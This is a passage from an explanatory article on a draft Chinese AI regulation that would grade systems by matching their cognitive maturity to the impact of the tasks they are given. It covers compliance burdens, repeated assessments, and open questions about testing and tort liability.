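Sun argues that AI is risky when these elements do not match, not simply because a system is powerful. A system might work continuously but fail to recognise abnormal situations, which would be a serious problem if someone's safety depended on it. Sun's medical example is a program that analyses large numbers of scans quickly but reasons poorly about rare and difficult diseases. Doctors could use it for the scans and make the difficult diagnoses themselves. A system that performs badly could likewise be given simpler work instead of being scrapped.

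The grades would determine a company's duties, the controls it needed and how strictly regulators supervised it. The draft presumes that a task has a high impact if it affects, among other things, health, liberty, equal opportunity, major property interests, education or employment. Deciding on a large business loan would probably qualify. Some uses would be banned whatever their grade, as exceptions to the matching principle.

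Caixin reported that the draft also responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. Grading could help if it spared simple systems from strict rules. It could also add work, because the assessment applies to a particular version, use and setting, and companies would have to repeat it when the system or task changed. Repeating it is necessary because, as Shen explained in 2019, an inspection of a system that keeps learning soon goes out of date.

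Sun acknowledges that the team still has to work out how to test cognitive maturity and how large a gap counts as a mismatch. Both are hard because a lender's model may be accurate for salaried workers but unreliable for shopkeepers, and a single grade would hide this. The team also has to settle how an assessment would affect liability under existing tort law. If a lender's model passed and then unfairly refused a shopkeeper, a court would have to decide whether the pass helped prove that the lender was not at fault.
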